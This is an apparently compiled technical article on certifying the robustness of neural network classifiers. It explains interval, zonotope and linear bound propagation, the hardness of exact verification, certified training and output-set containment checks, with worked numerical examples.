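# Certifying local robustness of neural network classifiers through output-set bounds

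## What does it mean to certify that a classifier's decision is stable?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. Changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice can change the class. Certifying local robustness means proving, for one particular input, that no change below a stated size changes the class. The proof has to cover infinitely many altered inputs, so testing the network on examples is not enough. A common method is to compute a set that contains every output the network can produce for the altered inputs, then check that every point in the set gives the same class.

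### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier with K classes is a function f that maps a vector of d numbers to a vector of K numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d = 784. The K outputs are scores called logits, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, usually with softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the decision can be analysed using the logits alone.

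The network computes the logits layer by layer. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function. The standard activation function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps a number z to max(0, z). One of Bollig's examples has three ReLU units, which receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Adding the first two outputs and subtracting the third gives max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of x₁ and x₂. This function is linear on each side of the line x₁ = x₂, equal to x₁ on one side and x₂ on the other. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, though a trained one has far more pieces.

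*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of worst-case changes to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem to find the right perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise rarely produces one unless the noise is large, but a search finds them with little computation. Many proposed defences withstood the attacks available at the time but later failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. When an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded, and a certificate rules out that possibility.

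### Local robustness as a geometric condition

A certificate must define precisely which changes to an input x count as small. The input set X contains every altered version of x that the proof must cover, and is usually a ball of radius ε around x. In the maximum norm, X contains every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε, which makes it a box. In the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared differences must be at most ε, which makes X round. The same ε allows much larger changes in the maximum norm, because a corner of the box lies at Euclidean distance ε√d from x, where d is the number of coordinates. For the 784-pixel picture, this distance is 28ε.

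The classifier is locally robust at x, for this input set, if it gives every x′ in X the same class as x. Call that class c, and call every other class a rival. The margin over a rival j is the logit of c minus the logit of j. Collect all the logit vectors y in which no margin is negative:

S = { y : y_c ≥ y_j for every rival j }

This is the correct-class region. Each of its K − 1 inequalities describes a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, so S is a convex cone, and multiplying all the logits of a point in S by the same positive number gives another point in S. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) formulates local robustness as the requirement that the output set f(X), the set of all logit vectors the network produces on X, lie inside S.

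Suppose a classifier with three classes has logits (5, 3, 1) at x, so the first class wins by margins of 2 and 4. An altered input with logits (2, 0, −2) leaves the decision unchanged, because all three logits fall by 3 and the margins stay the same. A single altered input with logits (3.9, 4.1, 0) is enough to refute robustness, because the first class's margin over the second is now −0.2. Only differences between logits matter, and a bound that tracks each logit separately can miss this.

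Ties lie on the boundary of S, and papers treat them differently. Fazlyab and colleagues count a zero margin as robust, as does *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026). *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the smallest margin to be strictly positive, while *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) assumes that ties do not occur. Bollig gives a tie to the class with the lowest index, so the decision can change even when the margin is zero. For example, if class 3 is correct and class 1 ties with it, the network outputs class 1. The region S as written includes its boundary, so a certificate means that no rival class ever scores strictly higher than the correct one. The conventions give different results only when the worst margin is exactly zero.

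Rounding is the more practical problem, because most proofs assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs in floating point, and the two can disagree near the boundary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for the field's annual contest. The organisers rerun each claimed counterexample in a fixed software environment and accept it fully only if it violates the property with zero tolerance. A counterexample that misses by at most 10⁻⁴ in the outputs still earns its tool full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

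### Why the exact output set is out of reach

An exact method exists for box-shaped input sets. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a polyhedron, so the network divides the input space into finitely many such pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that builds these pieces layer by layer, splitting each one wherever a unit of the next layer switches. For every piece and every half-space of the target region, it then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently. Applied to robustness, each program yields the smallest margin over one rival class on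 one piece. The input is robust if none of these margins is negative.

The difficulty is that the number of pieces can grow as n^(L·d) for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound is on the order of 100⁴, or a hundred million. For a 784-pixel image, the formula overestimates the number because the 200 hidden units have at most 2²⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but that limit is still about 10⁶⁰.

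Better algorithms skip most of the pieces, but complexity theory limits how well they can do in the worst case. Finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that found violations in polynomial time for every network would also solve a large family of combinatorial problems for which no polynomial-time method is known. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presented this result, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) upheld it after repairing flaws in both halves of the proof.

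One flaw is that the original argument relies on guessing a violating input and running it through the network, without showing that such an input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU unit, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Their version shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU units, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time if their number is bounded. A unit that stays on, or stays off, over the whole input set X requires no guess, which is why verification depends so much on the unstable neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative over X.

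The problem remains hard even for small networks. Sälzer and Lange show NP-hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide.

Froese and colleagues largely ruled out the remaining possibility that inputs with few coordinates might be easy, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This standard assumption is that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula built from three-part clauses, needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, enumerating the pieces is essentially the best possible exact method, because the input dimension has to appear in the exponent of the running time, multiplied by some constant, even for one hidden layer.

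In their proof, Froese and colleagues translate a graph problem into a network. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the task is to find k mutually connected nodes, one of each colour. They construct a network with only k inputs whose maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists, and at least 1 lower otherwise. An exact verifier whose running time grew much more slowly with the input dimension would therefore find these groups faster than is possible under the hypothesis. Depth is also an obstacle, since exact verification with unlimited layers is NP-hard even for a network with one input.

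The result does not rule out a smaller constant in the exponent, and whether that constant can fall below 1 is an open question. The result also concerns deliberately constructed worst cases. Networks trained on real data may be easier to certify, although Froese and colleagues see no natural assumption that would guarantee this.

### Verdicts, soundness and certified accuracy

Practical verifiers usually solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is a safe bound on the answer to the exact problem. They replace the output set with an enclosure, a simpler set that provably contains it. The crudest enclosure uses a separate interval for each logit. If the enclosure fits inside the correct-class region, so does the output set, and the input is robust. If the enclosure extends outside that region, either the network changes its decision for some allowed perturbation or the enclosure is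 too loose, and the bound alone doesn't show which.

A verifier can return one of three verdicts. An input is certified if the verifier has proved it robust, refuted if the verifier has found a perturbed input with a different class, and undecided otherwise. A sound verifier never certifies an input that is not robust. A complete verifier also decides every case, given enough time. Conservatism is the failure of a sound verifier to certify robust inputs, and it results from a loose relaxation.

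Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the verifier first computes a bound by relaxation. If the bound is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other. The unit is linear in each half, which usually tightens the bound. The verifier repeats this step until it has proved every branch or found a real violation. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every unstable unit.

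A method that is complete in principle therefore still leaves some cases undecided in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that hard instances often cannot be solved within a reasonable computing budget. How often this happens depends on the network and the time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that branch and bound, limited to 45 seconds per query, timed out on 1% of instances for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 5% for TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task.

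An undecided case is much less serious than a false certificate, and the scoring in VNN-COMP reflects this. Ladner and colleagues list 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer. A verifier can issue a false certificate even when its method is sound in theory, because the program that implements the method may have errors. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that verifiers made incorrect robustness claims on problems whose answers were known in advance.

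Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, a verifier certifies 700 of those, and an attack finds adversarial examples for another 120. Certified accuracy is 70%. Accuracy under attack is 78%, because it also counts the 80 images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats it as an interval that better verification can narrow. Papers on training networks for certification, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), use certified accuracy as their main measure.

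The figure depends on the quality of both the network and the verifier. To separate the two, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also reports a certified rate, which counts every certified input whether or not the network classifies it correctly. The certified rate is a better measure of how conservative the verifier is.

### What a certificate leaves out

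A certificate applies only to one input and one set of inputs around it. It does not cover images outside that set, even similar ones. For example, shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but it can turn pixels along the digit's edges from black to white, a change far larger than the usual ε in the maximum norm.

Certification also takes the network's original decision as given. Brau and colleagues stress that it establishes stability, not correctness. If the network is confidently wrong at x, the proof shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy can exclude such cases because the test set is labelled, but this isn't possible for inputs that arrive without labels after deployment.

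### Three ways to pose the problem

Several computational problems can test whether the output set lies inside the correct-class region. The three below would always give the same answer if solved exactly.

The per-class formulation checks one half-space at a time. For each rival class j, the verifier computes the minimum of f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ in X, or a lower bound on it. It certifies the input if all K − 1 bounds are zero or more, so a classifier with a thousand classes requires 999 problems per input. Boyer and colleagues call this the targeted approach because each problem concerns an attack aimed at one class.

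In the set-containment formulation, the verifier computes a single enclosure of the output set, without targeting a particular rival class, and then tests whether that enclosure lies inside the correct-class region. Fazlyab and colleagues state the verification problem in this form.

The merged formulation covers all rivals with one optimisation problem or one scalar output. The relevant quantity is the smallest margin over all rivals and all inputs in X, and Ren and colleagues write the robustness condition in terms of this margin. Boyer and colleagues let the solver choose both the rival class and the perturbed input, and call the resulting optimisation problem untargeted. A single lower bound of zero or more on the smallest margin certifies the input against every rival.

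## How can all of a network's possible outputs be bounded?

Most verifiers build an enclosure of the output set one layer at a time. They start from the input set, compute a set that contains everything the first layer can output, pass that set to the second layer, and continue until they reach the logits. The final set is a valid enclosure as long as no step drops a reachable point. The methods differ mainly in the shape of set they use. A simple shape takes little computation to update but includes many unreachable points, and this excess usually grows with depth.

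### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes. The units receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and output a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂). The logits are y₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and y₂ = 3a₁ − 3. At the input (1, −1) the logits are 4 and −3, so the network predicts class 1 by a margin of 7.

If each input coordinate can move by up to 1, then x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = −1 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. Substituting gives z₁ = e₁ + e₂, which ranges from −2 to 2, and z₂ = 2 + e₁ − e₂, which ranges from 0 to 4. Since z₂ is never negative, a₂ always equals z₂. The first unit is unstable because z₁ can be negative or positive.

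With one unstable unit, the exact output set is easy to find. It is a triangle in the plane of the two logits, with corners (0, −3), (8, −3) and (6, 3). The smallest margin in the triangle is 3, so the network is robust at this input.

### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes its two rules. In a linear layer, the method calculates an output's upper limit from the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. It swaps these choices to calculate the lower limit. At a ReLU, it applies the function to both limits.

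In the small network, a₁ lies between 0 and 2 and a₂ between 0 and 4. The rule for linear layers then puts y₁ between 0 and 10 and y₂ between −3 and 3. The enclosure is a rectangle with an area of 60, while the triangle has an area of 24.

The true maximum of y₁ is 8. Intervals give 10 because they combine the largest a₁ with the largest a₂. No single input produces both, because a₁ is largest only when e₂ = 1 and a₂ is largest only when e₂ = −1.

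The same fault matters more when the logits are compared. Both limits on y₂ and the lower limit on y₁ are exact, yet the rectangle has a corner at (0, 3), where class 2 scores 3 higher than class 1. The network cannot produce this output, because y₁ = 0 only when y₂ = −3 and y₂ = 3 only when y₁ = 6. Bounding the margin 2a₂ − 2a₁ + 3 without bounding the logits first raises its lower bound from −3 to −1, which is still too low to certify the input.

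### Zonotopes

Intervals fail here because they discard the fact that both hidden units depend on e₁ and e₂. A zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of line segments, keeps that information. A box is the special case in which the segments run along the axes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes equivalently by writing each neuron as a constant plus multiples of variables between −1 and 1, with the same variables shared by all neurons. The expressions for z₁ and z₂ above already have this form.

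A linear layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope exactly. The verifier multiplies the centre and each segment by the weight matrix and adds the bias to the centre. Only the ReLU step needs an approximation. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, carry it out one neuron at a time:

1. Find the range [l, u] of the unit's input. For the unstable unit this is [−2, 2].
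2. Replace the ReLU with a line of slope u / (u − l), here ½.
3. Find the largest and smallest gap between the ReLU and the line. For ½z₁, the gap is 0 at z₁ = 0 and 1 at both ends of the range.
4. Raise the line by half the largest gap, and add a new segment to cover what remains.

The result is a₁ = ½ + ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₃. The new variable e₃ is the price of the approximation, and each unstable unit adds one. Stable units add none. The final linear layer then gives

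y₁ = 4.5 + 2.5e₁ − 1.5e₂ + 0.5e₃
y₂ = −1.5 + 1.5e₁ + 1.5e₂ + 1.5e₃

This enclosure is a hexagon with an area of 48. The margin is y₁ − y₂ = 6 + e₁ − 3e₂ − e₃, which is at least 1, so the zonotope certifies the input. Most of the e₁ term cancels in the subtraction, which the interval bounds did not account for.

The zonotope's lower bound on the margin is still 2 below the true value of 3, because it lets e₃ vary freely although z₁ fixes its value in the real network. The zonotope's lower limit on y₂ is also looser than the intervals' limit, at −6 against −3, because the line ½z₁ drops to −1 where a ReLU outputs zero. Jovanović and colleagues point out that one relaxation is provably tighter than another for only a few pairs of methods. The other pairs are ranked by experiment.

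Some applications need a more flexible shape to bound the outputs. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) study networks that run on analogue circuits, where manufacturing variation alters the weights themselves. Bounding the outputs then requires multiplying one uncertain quantity by another, so they use polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the shared variables. Their small iris-flower classifier has a nominal accuracy of 92%. They could verify 88% of cases when the set covered one standard deviation of the variation, and 48% when it covered three.

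### Linear bounds

Another way to keep the dependence on the inputs is to bound each neuron above and below by linear functions. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which gives ½z₁ + 1 in the example. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

The zonotope step described above, known as DeepZ, amounts to choosing a lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used linear methods, give the lower line slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller error. They pick slope 1 if the unit's range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. The range [−2, 2] extends equally far in both directions, so they pick slope 0, which gives 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 1.

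To bound the margin 2a₂ − 2a₁ + 3 from below, the verifier replaces a₁ with its upper line because a₁ has a negative coefficient. This gives 5 + e₁ − 3e₂, which is at least 1. The zonotope gave the same bound because both methods use the same upper line.

| Method | Range of y₁ | Range of y₂ | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to 8 | −3 to 3 | 3 |
| Intervals | 0 to 10 | −3 to 3 | −3 |
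| Zonotope | 0 to 9 | −6 to 3 | 1 |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 9 | −3 to 3 | 1 |

The methods rank similarly on realistic networks. Jovanović and colleagues took one normally trained MNIST network and measured the share of images that each method certified as ε grew. The area under the resulting curve was 0.73 for intervals, 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for CROWN.

### Carrying bounds forward or substituting backward

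*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to combine these lines across layers. In forward mode, the verifier bounds each neuron in terms of the network's inputs, then uses those bounds to bound the next layer. In backward mode, the verifier writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU with the appropriate line, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

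Even with one hidden layer, the two modes can give different bounds on the margin, although they give the same range for each logit. If the verifier carries lines forward to y₁ and y₂ and then subtracts them, it uses the lower line for a₁ in y₁ and the upper line for a₁ in y₂. This treats a₁ as if it could take two values at once, and the margin bound falls from 1 to 0. Substituting backward from the margin combines the a₁ terms first, so only one line is needed for a₁.

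With more layers, this happens at every hidden unit. Xu and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers, inputs centred on (0, 1) and ε = 2. The first hidden layer outputs a₁ and a₂, and the two units in the next layer receive 4a₁ − 2a₂ and 2a₁ + a₂. The final output is the second unit's output minus twice the first's.

Forward mode bounds the two units separately. The first has an upper bound of 28, at a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 0, and the second has a lower bound of 0, at a₁ = a₂ = 0. The resulting lower bound on the output is −56, which is no better than the interval bound and again relies on a₁ taking two values at once. Backward mode combines the terms before choosing values for a₁ and a₂. This gives a lower bound of −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5, which cannot fall below −42. The true minimum is −33. Both modes give an upper bound of 24.29, compared with 32 for intervals and a true maximum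 of 18.86.

### What each method costs

Interval propagation computes two numbers per neuron instead of one, so it takes about twice as long as an ordinary run of the network. For the other methods, the slowdown factor depends on the size of the network.

Propagating a zonotope through a network multiplies the computation of an ordinary run by roughly the number of segments. According to Koller and colleagues, it takes on the order of n²qκ operations, where κ is the number of layers, n is the maximum number of neurons per layer, and q is the number of segments. A zonotope has at most one segment for each input coordinate and one for each hidden unit, so a 784-pixel image and two hidden layers of 100 units can produce 984. If every layer, including the input, doubles in width, an ordinary run takes four times as many operations and a zonotope pass takes eight times as many.

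Forward linear bounds multiply the computation by the number of perturbed inputs, 784 in this case. A backward pass multiplies it only by the number of outputs, which is 10 for a ten-class problem, but the verifier needs the input range of every hidden unit before it can draw the lines. Computing those ranges by backward passes too gives the tightest result, but raises the factor to about 210 because every hidden unit also needs a pass. Xu and colleagues describe a hybrid that uses intervals for the hidden units and a single backward pass for the outputs. This reduces the factor to 10 again, though loose hidden ranges make the lines looser.

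The computation needed for all these methods grows polynomially with the size of the network, unlike that for exact verification in the worst case. Koller and colleagues ran a zonotope through a six-layer convolutional network for each of 10,000 MNIST test images in a total of about 30 minutes, or roughly a fifth of a second per image.

### Bounding the output set from inside as well as outside

A verifier can also split an unstable unit into its two cases, as branch and bound does, instead of approximating the ReLU. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, divide a zonotope at the points where units switch on or off. They enclose each piece in a zonotope that keeps the original segment directions but shortens the segments where possible. Then they set the coordinates of the inactive units to zero, which applies the ReLU exactly. The output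 set is enclosed by a collection of zonotopes, which together need not be convex.

For a network with five hidden layers of 30 units, the number of pieces can reach 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Kopetzki and Günnemann therefore cap the number of pieces and use a single box in place of any zonotope that would need too many pieces. On clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, allowing more pieces per layer increased the number of certified images, but raising the cap on the total number of pieces beyond 10,000 made no difference.

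The second method approximates the output set from the inside. For each piece, it uses a linear program to search for a large zonotope that fits entirely within the piece, again by shrinking the original segments. Every point in the resulting set is an output that the network produces for some allowed input.

In the small network, one solution of this program restricts e₁ and e₂ to values between 0 and 1. The corresponding outputs form a parallelogram inside the triangle, with corners (4, −3), (7, 0), (6, 3) and (3, 0). Its smallest margin is 3. The zonotope computed earlier guarantees a margin of at least 1, so the true minimum is between 1 and 3.

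An inner approximation can also prove that the network is not robust. It contains only outputs the network can produce, so if it extends into another class's region, some allowed input changes the class. An outer approximation that extends into that region doesn't show whether the network is robust, because it may include outputs the network can't produce.

A successful attack also proves non-robustness, and it produces an input that the network misclassifies. The usual benchmark is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error. When each feature could change independently by up to the same amount, the inner method disproved robustness for about as many inputs as PGD did. It did better than PGD when the input set made features change together, as when every pixel brightens at once.

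Inner sets also describe the spread of outputs much better than sampling does. Kopetzki and Günnemann fed a billion corners of an input box through an image-reconstructing network. The resulting pixel ranges were about half as wide as those of the inner approximation, which contains only outputs the network can reach.

They also compared their outer method with an exact one on 29 correctly classified samples from the iris dataset, using a network with one hidden layer of four units. At ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, the outer method certified all 29 in about half a millisecond. The exact method took nearly 15 milliseconds and certified 28, because it failed to solve an optimisation problem for the remaining sample. At ε = 0.02, the outer method again certified all 29, while the exact method had not finished after three days.

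This is weak evidence about tightness because every sample was robust at these radii, so even a fairly loose enclosure could have passed. The three-day run also doesn't show that the problem is hard. Four hidden units have at most 16 on-off patterns, and the piece-by-piece algorithm of Froese and colleagues would need only a few linear programs for each. Kopetzki and Günnemann suggest that the exact tool was slow because it describes sets by their bounding half-spaces, which take a lot of computation to pass through a ReLU.

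### Training networks to have small enclosures

An enclosure's looseness depends on the network as well as the method. Koller and colleagues trained MNIST networks with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method. The networks kept 98.40% accuracy under a PGD attack at ε = 0.1, but a single zonotope pass certified none of the test images. The networks may well have been robust, but their enclosures were far too large to prove it.

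Certified training deals with this by minimising a quantity that includes the bound. In practice, tighter bounds tend to give worse results, although they would give better ones with a perfect optimiser. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at ε = 0.3, using each one for both training and certification. Intervals certified 86.8% of images, CROWN 70.2% and DeepZ 69.8%.

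Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter bounds are harder for gradient descent to optimise. CROWN's bounds can jump when the weights or biases change slightly. The unstable unit in the small network is exactly at such a jump, because its range extends equally far below and above zero. If training raised that unit's bias by a tiny amount, CROWN would switch the lower line from slope 0 to slope 1, and the lower bound on y₂ would drop from −3 to almost −9. DeepZ's bounds don't jump, but the slope of each line depends on the weights of earlier layers, and these dependencies multiply with depth until the bound is a very complicated function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues also tried altering the relaxations to remove these faults, but the changes usually made something else worse, and none of the altered versions beat intervals.

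Set-based training, the method of Koller and colleagues, uses zonotopes in a different way. Other certified training methods take the worst output in the enclosure and compute one gradient from it. Koller and colleagues penalise the size of the whole enclosure:

(1 − τ) × classification loss at the centre + (τ / ε) × size of the enclosure

The volume of a zonotope is slow to compute, so the method measures size from the segments instead. This measure is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of all the segments, divided by the number of outputs. For the hexagon above, it is about 1.97. Each training step shortens the segments, which pulls the outputs towards the centre. The parameter τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. On MNIST, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased certified accuracy from 89.40% to 94.03% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.87% to 97.57%.

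Koller and colleagues compared the method with interval training and with SABR, which propagates smaller boxes around adversarial examples. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, computed with one zonotope pass per image. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of everyday images.

| Dataset and ε | Interval training | SABR | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
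| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.58 | 92.80 | 95.89 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 46.93 | 12.62 | 39.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.83 | 39.96 | 37.79 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.89 | 3.68 | 0.02 |

Set-based training leads only on MNIST, and its lead over intervals there is smaller than the variation between training runs. It does better on measures that don't depend on a proof. On CIFAR-10 it kept 55.17% accuracy under attack, against 48.04% for SABR. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 17 points for set-based training and 8 for SABR, so a single zonotope pass may have missed more robust images for set-based training.

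Other groups have since applied the idea beyond classifiers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies it to networks that certify the safety of a controlled system. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies it to robots that act on camera images, and compares the width of the enclosure with the largest deviation an attack could find inside the same set. The median ratio of width to deviation was 16.38 with set-based training, which is still a wide gap, and above 500 for the three controls.

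The highest certified accuracies come from training with interval bounds and then certifying with a much stronger verifier. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* combines an interval bound with a second term that trains the network to match the predictions of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. Its networks reach certified accuracies of 98.53% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, the best figures among the ReLU networks in the paper's comparison. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius 8/255, the method reaches 35.84%, behind the 40.39% of SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change.

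These numbers are not directly comparable with those for set-based training, because they come from a seven-layer network and a branch-and-bound verifier. For example, plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 certifies 55.99% in this comparison and 36.83% in that of Koller and colleagues. The distillation method adds 9 points to the 55.99%. Strong verification cannot replace certified training, however. The same verifier, given the adversarially trained teachers and 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images it tried.

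## How is an output bound checked against the region of the correct class?

After enclosing the output set, a verifier must check whether the enclosure fits inside the correct-class region S. This check is usually quick because S has one flat boundary per rival class. The verifier only has to compute how far the enclosure reaches towards each boundary, and simple formulas do this for the common enclosure shapes. The check can become very hard when the target set has a less convenient description.

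### One containment check equals K − 1 half-space checks

Let Y be a set of logit vectors and c the correct class. Y lies inside S, the region of the correct class, exactly when the maximum of y_j − y_c over Y is at most zero for every rival class j.

To prove this, suppose first that Y lies inside S, and let j be any rival class. Every point of S satisfies y_c ≥ y_j, so the maximum of y_j − y_c over Y is at most zero.

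Now suppose that all K − 1 maxima are at most zero. For any point y in Y and any rival j, y_j − y_c is at most its maximum over Y, so it is at most zero. Every point of Y therefore satisfies all the inequalities that define S, so Y lies inside S.

For a fixed enclosure, one containment check and K − 1 half-space checks always give the same result, because they differ only in the order of "for every point" and "for every rival". A verifier can also take the largest of the K − 1 maxima and compare it with zero. The formulations can differ in strength only if the verifier computes a different bound for each rival, as methods with class-specific relaxations do.

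The proof doesn't require Y to be convex. A collection of zonotopes, like the one Kopetzki and Günnemann compute, passes if each zonotope passes. Replacing the exact output set with its convex hull wouldn't change the result of the check, because a half-space that contains a set also contains its convex hull. An enclosure therefore fails on a robust input only if it extends beyond that hull.

### Formulas for common enclosures

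The support function of a set gives the largest value that a weighted sum of the coordinates takes on the set:

h_Y(a) = the maximum of a·y over all y in Y

To compare a rival class j with the correct class c, the verifier uses the vector a with 1 in position j, −1 in position c and 0 elsewhere, so that a·y = y_j − y_c. It then checks whether h_Y(a) ≤ 0 for each of the K − 1 such vectors.

For a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, every coordinate can vary on its own. The maximum combines the rival's highest logit with the correct class's lowest:

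h_Y(a) = u_j − l_c

A box therefore passes only if the correct class's interval lies entirely above every rival's interval, or just touches it.

A zonotope consists of the points m + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, where m is the centre, the vectors g_i are the segments and each β_i ranges from −1 to 1. Multiplying by a gives a·m plus a sum of terms β_i(a·g_i). Each β_i appears in only one term, so the maximum sets it to 1 where a·g_i is positive and to −1 where it is negative:

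h_Y(a) = a·m + |a·g₁| + … + |a·g_q|

An ellipsoid has the same form, except that the squares of the β_i must sum to at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then replaces the sum of absolute values with the length of a vector:

h_Y(a) = a·m + √((a·g₁)² + … + (a·g_q)²)

*Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) treats zonotopes and ellipsoids as members of one family, in which the p-norm of the vector β is at most 1. The support function always uses the dual norm, whose exponent p* satisfies 1/p + 1/p* = 1. Zonotopes have p = ∞ and p* = 1, so their dual norm is the sum of absolute values, while ellipsoids have p = p* = 2.

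For the zonotope from the two-class network in the previous section, y₂ − y₁ = −6 − e₁ + 3e₂ + e₃. The formula gives a maximum of −6 + 1 + 3 + 1 = −1, so y₁ exceeds y₂ by at least 1, as found there. If the verifier first enclosed this zonotope in a box, the highest y₂ would be 3 and the lowest y₁ would be 0, so the check would fail.

No such formula exists for a general polytope, the set of points that satisfy a list of inequalities Ay ≤ b. The verifier has to solve a linear program for each rival class, maximising y_j − y_c subject to those inequalities. This takes polynomial time but can be much slower than using a formula. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a verifier that cuts zonotopes with extra inequalities, after which the formula above no longer gives exact limits. On 45 queries about ACAS Xu, a set of networks that issue steering advice to prevent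 aircraft collisions, computing exact limits with linear programs took an average of 823.3 seconds per query, compared with 1.0 second for a quick approximation. The verifier needed almost as many subproblems per query with the exact limits (277.0) as with the approximation (277.6).

### A three-class example

Suppose that class 1 is correct and that a network's logits on the input set are exactly (2 + t, 1 + t, 0), where t ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. The logit for class 1 is always 1 greater than the logit for class 2. It exceeds the logit for class 3 by 2 + t, which is at least 0.5, so the network is robust on this input set.

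In the smallest box around these outputs, the class-1 logit ranges from 0.5 to 3.5, the class-2 logit ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, and the class-3 logit is fixed at 0. The output set itself is a line segment, which is a zonotope with centre (2, 1, 0) and the single segment (1.5, 1.5, 0).

| Quantity | Box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Largest y₂ − y₁ | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Largest y₃ − y₁ | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 |
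| Certified? | No | Yes |

The box fails because it contains the point (0.5, 2.5, 0), which pairs the lowest class-1 logit with the highest class-2 logit. The network produces these two logits at different values of t, −1.5 and 1.5 respectively. The zonotope passes with worst margins of 1 and 0.5, because the shared variable t cancels when the verifier subtracts one logit from the other.

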